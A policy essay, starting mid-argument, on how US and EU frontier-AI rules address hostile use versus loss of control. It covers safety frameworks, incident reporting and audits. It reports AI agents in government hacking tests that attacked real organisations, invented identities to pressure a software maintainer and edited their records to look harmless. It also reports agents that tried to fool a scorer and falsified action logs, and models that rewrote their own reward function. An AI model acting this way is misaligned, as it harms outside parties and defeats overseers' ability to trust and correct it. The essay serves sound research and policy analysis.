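MIRI also explained why tests for autonomy would be harder than tests for misuse. Experts can test for misuse by choosing a dangerous task and seeing whether a person can complete it with the model's help, but to test for autonomy they have to discover everything the model can do, including things nobody thought to ask for. MIRI admitted that this would probably take significant new research, which makes it difficult to draft a statute requiring such tests. It argued that the research should start before models became more capable.

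The senators did not adopt the main recommendation. They and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with 90 days to review a model and the power to prohibit its deployment. The bill added radiological threats to the list but barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office would have had to study "new risks" every two years, but it could not have refused a model because of what those studies found.

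In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie welcomed the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment". The bill's text does not support the claim about misalignment, because it assigned nobody to look for misaligned models, though a cyber test might catch one by accident.

The bill did not advance after it was introduced. The congressional term ended two weeks later, and Romney left the Senate. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the bill as defunct.

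### Which measures also help against loss of control

Measures that work by finding a hostile person do nothing when there isn't one, but limits on what any person or system can do with a model or to a target can help either way.

| Measure | Does it help against loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Securing weights | Yes. It makes it harder for a model to copy itself out, as well as for a thief to take it. |
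| Capability tests | Partly. They show what a system could do if it escaped, but not whether it would try. |
| Monitoring | Yes, if it covers the company's own agents as well as its customers. |
| Stronger defences for networks | Partly. An escaped agent finds fewer ways in, but a system that already has access does not need one. |
| DNA screening | Partly. The check on the sequence applies whoever or whatever places the order. |
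| Refusal training | Very little. It governs how a model answers requests, and may not affect what it does unasked. |
| Customer checks and tiered access | Very little. A trustworthy customer can run a misaligned model. |
| Criminal law | Almost none. An AI system does not fear prison, and its operator may have intended no crime. |

Weight security is the clearest overlap between the two kinds of regulation, at least at first, as MIRI expected. Measures against thieves may not be enough to stop a model from escaping later, because a thief usually starts outside the company's network while the model is already inside it. MIRI wanted industry standards to require stricter protection well before tests showed that any model could escape, since specialised security is slow and expensive to build.

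Capability tests are useful for both purposes because hacking skill is dangerous whoever directs it. Officials could learn from the order's classified benchmark that a model would be hard to contain if it escaped. But the order's remedy is to give the government and trusted partners early access, which does not change how the model behaves inside the company that made it.

The attack on Hugging Face came six weeks after Trump signed the order. The framework would probably not have prevented it, even if it had been finished and every developer had taken part, because OpenAI was running an internal test and the government's access is tied to a planned release. The licensing stage of the 2024 bill had the same gap. The bill defined "deploy" as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so the office could not have used its power over deployment to stop a company from using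 a dangerous model internally.

A law can be stricter without covering more kinds of danger. The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would make NSA review compulsory before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. The reviews would still look for the same kinds of danger: serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

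### The case for keeping the rules narrow

Officials still have good reasons to start with hostile use. The evidence is clearer, since criminals already break into computers and states have already built chemical and nuclear weapons. Officials know what an attack looks like and can measure whether a model makes one easier. They have nothing comparable for a permanent loss of control, which has never happened. This advantage has shrunk since July 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face was a real break-in that nobody hostile directed.

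Another advantage of these rules is that they can build on existing law. Governments have long prosecuted hackers, vetted buyers and controlled goods with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of advanced models to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on such goods. Legislators can borrow definitions and staff from these systems, whereas a duty to prevent misalignment would depend on tests that researchers are still inventing.

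But old laws don't always suit new technology. The government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5, apparently after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules "a strained fit". So even the narrow approach needs some new legislation for officials to apply it predictably.

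The political argument is probably the best of the three. Republicans and Democrats who disagree about regulating AI can agree on keeping it from terrorists and foreign spies. The 2024 bill had sponsors from both parties, and so does the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. FedScoop reported that the Act would have the NSA write a plan for protecting AI systems from foreign adversaries. A narrow law would protect more people than a broad one that couldn't pass, and some of its measures, such as securing model weights, would also serve long-term survival.

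Politicians may agree on more than hostile use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice already lists loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattack. In the United States, the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 promised internal controls to stop models from hacking in unintended ways, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Two months later, House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

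## The argument that survival needs more than stopping hostile users

Rules aimed at hostile users are enough only if hostile users are most of the danger. People who want broader rules doubt this, and their case has five premises:

1. Developers may, in the foreseeable future, build AI systems able to take control away from humanity.
2. Such systems might do so even though no user is hostile.
3. Nobody could undo the result.
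4. Rules on who may use AI, and for what, do not act on such cases.
5. Developers and states will take too much risk if nobody stops them.

The conclusion is that governments must regulate development itself: what companies train, how they test it and what they run internally.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that even well-meaning developers may build systems with unintended goals, that people may then permanently lose control, and that competition gives companies and armies an incentive to cut corners. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a bolder argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung holds that AI capable of disempowering humanity is feasible by 2100, and that rivalry will lead someone to build it. He thinks it will be misaligned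 because alignment is so difficult, and will try to take over because power helps with almost any goal.

Dung is making a prediction, whereas the five premises only support a policy. The argument for the policy requires a real chance of disaster but doesn't require disaster to be probable, so doubts that would defeat Dung's argument may not defeat this one.

### How soon such systems could exist

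Bengio, Hinton and colleagues see no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at human level, and they think we must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical fields within this decade or the next. AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and a program can work faster than a person and run in millions of copies. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think AI might be smarter than the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025).

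Sceptics question when AGI will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Broughel points out that scientists still disagree about whether AGI is achievable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

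Narayanan's forecast is about effects on society, which can lag far behind the technology because hospitals, banks and factories are slow to change how they work. But the danger from a company's internal use of a new model can arise before the rest of the economy adopts the technology.

If capabilities also take decades, the argument still holds, but it supports a different policy. A government with forty years would do better to fund research and monitoring now than to restrict training, but it could not be sure of having that long. When Broughel wrote, no model could do anything close to the 16-hour tasks that METR has since measured, although those tasks are tidier than real work.

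### Whether AI could take control without a hostile user

The theoretical case rests on Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about useful intermediate steps, which also has a mathematical version. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, for most reward functions, a reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy is to seek power by keeping many options open. The proof concerns agents that have found the best strategy. Real training produces much less perfect agents, so experiments are needed to find out how far the theory applies to them.

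Uuk and colleagues reviewed those experiments, grading 19 studies of eight abilities and tendencies that writers on loss of control consider important. Three raters separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability or tendency, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A serious failure on any of these made the evidence "speculative". Evidence with lesser problems could make an ability or tendency "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the results.

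| Ability or tendency | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting independently towards goals | Weakly plausible | Three studies for, mostly on narrow technical tasks |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Six for, one against; most experimenters steered the model towards deceit |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two for, under artificial conditions |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Two for, both using invented crises |
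| Learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible | One for, though the behaviour may have been random |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Two for, in controlled settings |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative | One for, one against |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible | Three for, three against, including the best-designed study |

These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities. A danger can be large even when the evidence for it is poor, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading "weakly plausible" as "unlikely". The evidence will be hard to improve, partly because nobody can responsibly release a model to find out whether it would spread across the real internet.

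The reward-hacking studies offer a weak positive result. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce the same behaviour without a curriculum built to encourage it.

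The grades depend on how strictly the raters score. Under stricter scoring, only strategic deception remains even weakly plausible, while under generous scoring both deception and independent action become highly plausible. The choice of studies probably favours alarming results, because Uuk and colleagues looked for influential work and null results attract less attention. All three raters also have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause on training the most powerful models. These biases would push the raters towards alarm, so they don't explain the raters' cautious verdict.

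The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025. Its judgement on situational awareness already looks out of date, since the International AI Safety Report found that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

Newer evidence comes from *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to the report, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running a hacking exercise with seven models, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

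In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

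AISI made this easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against hacking, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. Faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it cannot say how often such behaviour would occur outside tests.

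AISI was also unsure whether the agent knew its targets were real. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

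Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations, or about one run in 47,000. AISI's rate of such accidents was much higher, at one in 12, but the two rates are not comparable because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's agents got out only when someone had configured the test wrongly. In Anthropic's cases, the oldest model recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking, while the newest, a research prototype, stopped on its own. That is encouraging, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

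The AISI runs are good evidence that an attack can happen without a hostile user, since the user was a government safety institute. They are much weaker evidence that AI could disempower humanity, because one alert maintainer stopped the most serious attempt.

People could also lose control passively, by handing decisions to AI under competitive pressure, a danger that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also stress. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, so its weak findings on deception and self-preservation don't apply here. LeCun's argument that machines have no drive to preserve themselves doesn't apply either.

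### Whether people could recover

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for recovery in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a technology that people can adapt to and govern by ordinary means, and want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience means strengthening society so it can withstand failures and attacks and repair the damage. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

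Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls policies that keep AI out of the wrong hands "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint. Such a policy fails if one company publishes a dangerous model or one thief steals one. Resilience spreads defences across society, so one failure need not be fatal.

The follow-up, as quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, lists three features of an extraordinary intervention. Such an intervention restricts activity because of harms that are expected but have not yet happened, limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. Some rules on development are less extraordinary than others. Requiring a licence for training, for example, would have the first feature but need not have the third, since a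 legislature could pass the requirement like any other law.

AISI's experience partly supports the case for resilience. An ordinary code review stopped the malicious code, and AISI afterwards advised organisations mainly to follow standard security practice. But AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent.

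Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. A new virus can spread in weeks, while a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. They make this point about malicious people, but it would also apply if a misaligned AI system released the virus. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues add that highly capable AI will eventually get round human-built defences. Society would then need AI to defend itself, and could rely on that AI only after solving the alignment problem.

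The disagreement is partly about which outcomes to plan for. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible, and they do not attach probabilities to it. Someone could accept their median and still worry about a 5% chance of something far worse. Resilience helps in that case too, as long as failures start small enough for people to notice and repair, but people can't build it after a first serious failure that they can't recover from.

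### Whether rules on access and use already help

Rules on access and use can also help prevent loss of control. Securing weights and monitoring a company's own agents help against both hostile use and loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues note that research on persuasion and self-copying does too. The filters that AISI switched off for its runs exist to stop criminals from using models for hacking, but they might also have blocked some of the agents' actions.

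The same runs show the limits of this overlap. Developers let AISI switch the filters off because they trusted it. Any system of vetted access makes such exceptions for the people who most need a model's full abilities, and a developer can always exempt itself. AISI was about as trustworthy a customer as a developer could find, but vetting it did not change how the agents behaved.

Barnett and Scher's ratings of possible futures support the same conclusion. In one future, the US government takes control of the most advanced AI development and limits who can get the technology. They rate the risk of misuse in that future as low, but the risk of loss of control as high. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they are plausible because a government can keep a model away from every terrorist and still fail to control it.

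More accurately, the premise is that rules on access and use somewhat reduce the danger from non-hostile causes but leave much of it in place. The argument still holds if the remaining danger is large.

### Whether developers will hold back on their own

Broughel thinks private companies often have strong incentives to fix problems they cause, because accidents lose them money and damage their reputations. He praises voluntary efforts such as OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety and alignment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their riskier work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, which gives his view some support.

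Those pauses came after the accidents, and the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. A company's incentive to prevent harm also weakens as the possible harm grows. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, the company may have to pay for all of it. If the damage is a hundred times what the company is worth, the owners can lose only the company, and everyone else bears the rest. In the extreme case, extinction, the owners would share the loss with 8 billion people who received none of the profits.

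Restraint also has to be nearly universal. Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice they do not decide independently, because a company that sees its rivals hold back may find it easier to do the same, or may see a chance to get ahead.

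States face the same temptation. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, calls bans and pauses largely futile because many countries will not give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing. Thierer wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. He means his argument as an objection to regulation, but it also describes well why states left to themselves take too much risk. If he is right, broad rules are more necessary and harder to achieve.

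### What broader rules might cost

Even if all five premises are true, the rules could do more harm than good. Thierer writes that "saying no" does hidden harm, such as lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. He also argues that people learn to make technology safe by trial and error, and that regulation cut this learning short for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years, causing countless deaths.

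Broughel and Thierer both think prevention can create new dangers to survival. Broughel argues that a pause might stop careful companies while rogue states and criminals carry on, and that global surveillance to enforce a ban could lead to a worldwide totalitarian regime. Thierer adds that blocking new technology could deprive people of the means to reduce other risks.

Broughel's most important objection is that some advocates of AI regulation reason like the victim in "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. He thinks these advocates treat any sacrifice as worthwhile if it slightly reduces the chance of human extinction. He wants them first to show with evidence that the problem exists and that their solution would work.

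This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the premises here do not require a probability that small. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Governments already spend heavily to prevent disasters on that scale. Broughel accepts the strictest controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, so he disagrees with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues mainly about how likely the harm is and how strong the evidence is.

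Broughel's demand for evidence is harder to meet for extinction than for most dangers, because nobody could regulate after it happened. Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators should adjust the amount of evidence they expect according to the kind of risk, since dangers with complicated causes will always look less proven than simple ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify accepting every frightening story. The AISI runs are the kind of evidence Broughel asks for, at least for the claim that agents will deceive people unprompted.

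Broughel also compares prevention with resilience in eight scenarios and finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none. This is weaker support for resilience than it sounds, because in those four scenarios AGI is impossible or harmless, or no policy can achieve the desired result. In every scenario where the danger is real and a policy could work, he leaves the choice open.

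Thierer's point about trial and error is stronger, because developers need to learn from mistakes and a rule that stopped all experiments would stop that learning. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Both considerations favour rules that exempt small and weak systems and become stricter as the possible damage grows.

### Why the answer depends on the shares

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that over some long period hostile use has a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, loss of control 5% and structural harm 4%, and that the three risks are independent. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three, so the total risk is

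1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 11.5%.

A law that cut the risk from hostile use by 90%, to 0.3%, would be a remarkable success, but the total risk would fall only to 9.1%. Even eliminating hostile use would leave 8.8%. If the risk from hostile use were instead 8% and the other two risks were 1% each, the same law would cut the total from 9.8% to 2.8%.

The table compares this law with rules on development that halve the other two risks.

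| Policy | Total risk if the shares are 3%, 5% and 4% | Total risk if the shares are 8%, 1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| Cut hostile use by 90% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Halve loss of control and structural harm | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Do both | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Halve loss of control and structural harm, but double hostile use | 10.2% | 16.8% |

The last row represents Broughel's fear that restricting careful developers would help dangerous people. There, the rules double the danger from hostile use. They still reduce the total danger somewhat if hostile use is the smaller part of it, but they increase the total greatly if hostile use is most of it.

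Safeguards can also overlap. If the law against hostile use also cut the risk of loss of control by 30%, for example through better security, the total in the first case would fall to 7.6% instead of 9.1%. The assumption that the three risks are independent is also doubtful, since a race between states could raise all of them at once, and slowing the race could lower them.

Nobody knows how much of the risk comes from hostile use and how much from other sources. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, which would make it by far the largest risk. Narayanan writes in his slides that there is work to do on catastrophic risk "but we're on track". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise, and Uuk and colleagues decline to estimate a probability. They have all read much of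 the same evidence, so their disagreement comes largely from how they expect future systems to differ from present ones, which tests on present systems cannot settle.

A government can act before choosing one set of shares. In the example, adopting both policies is better than adopting either alone, whichever set is right, as long as the rules on development do not greatly increase hostile use. The government can also start with rules that produce information. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and Uuk and colleagues call for independent risk assessments and incident reports. Such rules cost far less than a ban, and their records would help governments estimate how much of the danger comes from people who mean no harm.

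## Safety plans, incident reports and audits required of developers

The European Union and three American states already have rules that mainly require AI developers to provide information. Developers don't need permission to build a model, but they must write a plan for managing its dangers, publish part of that plan and report serious accidents. Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor to check that they comply. These laws build on plans that companies first wrote voluntarily.

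### Company promises

A safety framework is a developer's written plan linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. It consists largely of if-then commitments. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this ability, its developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that can't ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, such a developer would probably have to stop development once tests showed that the model was near the tripwire.

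The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they build the weapon, but nobody can run that test, so developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close to it. A careful developer therefore adds the safeguards before it is sure it needs them.

Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who doubts they will ever arrive can support the same if-then commitment, because the sceptic expects it to require little more than running the tests.

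By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed safety frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. Some promises were firmer than others. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if its safeguards fell behind. Google said it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it did not commit to pausing. OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if it rated the model's risk "high" or lower after safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged how much the safeguards had reduced the risk.

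Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so Anthropic removed the pledge from the situation where it would have mattered most. The company can still choose to pause, as it did with some of its riskier work in August 2026, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

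### The European Code, step by step

The EU's AI Act makes such planning a legal duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in more detail through ten commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance, and companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

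A signatory first writes a safety framework. The framework describes the quick tests the signatory will run at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training, and the safeguards it will add as capability rises. It also forecasts when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The signatory gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

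The company then identifies the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation

The company must therefore address loss of control, which neither the Romney framework nor the Senate bill that followed it required. It must also look for other large-scale risks and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

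For each risk, the company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate". The testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, which partly addresses MIRI's worry that testers miss whatever they don't think to ask about.

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written itself. It must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. Suppose it sets a tier for models that can copy themselves to another network without help. A model that can do this only with hints has not reached the tier. But the testers may have missed a better method, so a company applying a sensible margin would treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

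If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's output and limiting access to vetted users. The company must also state which potential thieves, including its own staff, its security should stop. It can skip the security commitment for a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing the weaker model.

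The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, though the Office can allow a few more weeks if the company supplies an interim version. In the report, the company must justify its decision to proceed and list the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely only on the company's summary. It must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models, which is useful to know because AI may speed up its own development.

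Reporting deadlines for accidents depend on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

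### Three American states

California was the first state to act. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

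Much of the wording is the same in all three laws: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For Illinois, the table uses the bill as the state senate passed it, and summaries of the signed law match it on deadlines, start dates and audits.

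| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same, with an exemption for academic research at universities in the state | Same as California |
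| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same |
| Loss of control | Included, if the harm is that large | Same | Same |
| Internal use | The plan must cover it, and the state gets a summary of risk assessments about every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
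| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

In each state, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside involvement in them. A false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

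California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but only those whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees would have to rely on ordinary employment law. The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections and audits that were in earlier versions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all of them. That seems right for large companies, but the penalties for failing to file reports apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model, fail to report an accident and owe no penalty under these laws. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way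 to spare developers that can't afford the paperwork, but it is a poor way to identify those that might build something dangerous.

### What an auditor would check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, describes the requirement in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as part of a broader move away from relying on what developers report about themselves.

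Under the senate's text, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

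These are sensible protections, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The scope of the audit is a bigger limitation. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means having a plan that covers the required subjects and following it. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak plan.

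Two California bills address the quality of AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as its sponsors drafted it in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but certifiers could compete for their business by being lenient unless the state was willing to withdraw approval from lax ones. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules against conflicts of interest.

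On 29 September 2026 at the White House, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that also provides for auditing. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta signed, though it had refused to sign the European Code a year earlier. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court, and companies can drop such a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

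### Whether the duties reach harm that nobody intended

The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers three cases. The first is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which normally involves a hostile user. The second is a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and the third is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The last two don't require anyone to intend harm, so developers must plan for misaligned models as well as terrorists. They must also plan for a model that gets around oversight while the company is using it internally. This improves on Executive Order 14409, which ties the government's early access to a planned release.

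These laws mostly don't cover structural harm. They define a catastrophe as the result of a single incident, but people under competitive pressure hand over decisions to AI gradually. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which might include an army's use of a model that works as intended. The European Code is broader because it requires companies to look for risks beyond the four it names. But each company assesses its own models, so its assessments could miss risks that come from a race between companies.

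Planning duties cover more than reporting duties, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If the Code covered the models in that test, a signatory in OpenAI's position would have had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

It is unclear whether the attack counts as a "critical safety incident" under the state laws. The term generally requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer, and some falsified records of their actions, during a test of hacking rather than deceit. Whether this showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe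 is a matter of judgement, and the developer would make that judgement first.

The treatment of escaped weights is even odder. If a model copied its weights to a server abroad and nobody was hurt, the clause on stolen or leaked weights would not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the escape only if it met the test for deception. Yet an escaped copy is among the clearest warnings a government could get, and the best time to act on it is before anyone is hurt. The Code's five-day rule is much better suited to protecting human survival because it depends on what the model has visibly done.

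### Who could stop a project

None of the three state laws includes a power to forbid a training run or a release. New York will bar large developers from building or running frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the Illinois bill has a similar rule. This requirement differs from a licence because the statement mainly gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither text provides for refusing it on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

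New York's original version was tougher. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the attorney general seek a court order. The amended enforcement section mentions only penalties, and they are smaller.

These laws come closest to restraining developers through the companies' own plans. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a written promise not to release a certain kind of model has legal force. The developer can still change that promise, but in California it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic dropped its pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require it to keep the old policy. Developers also have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because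 they are less likely to be fined if they promise little.

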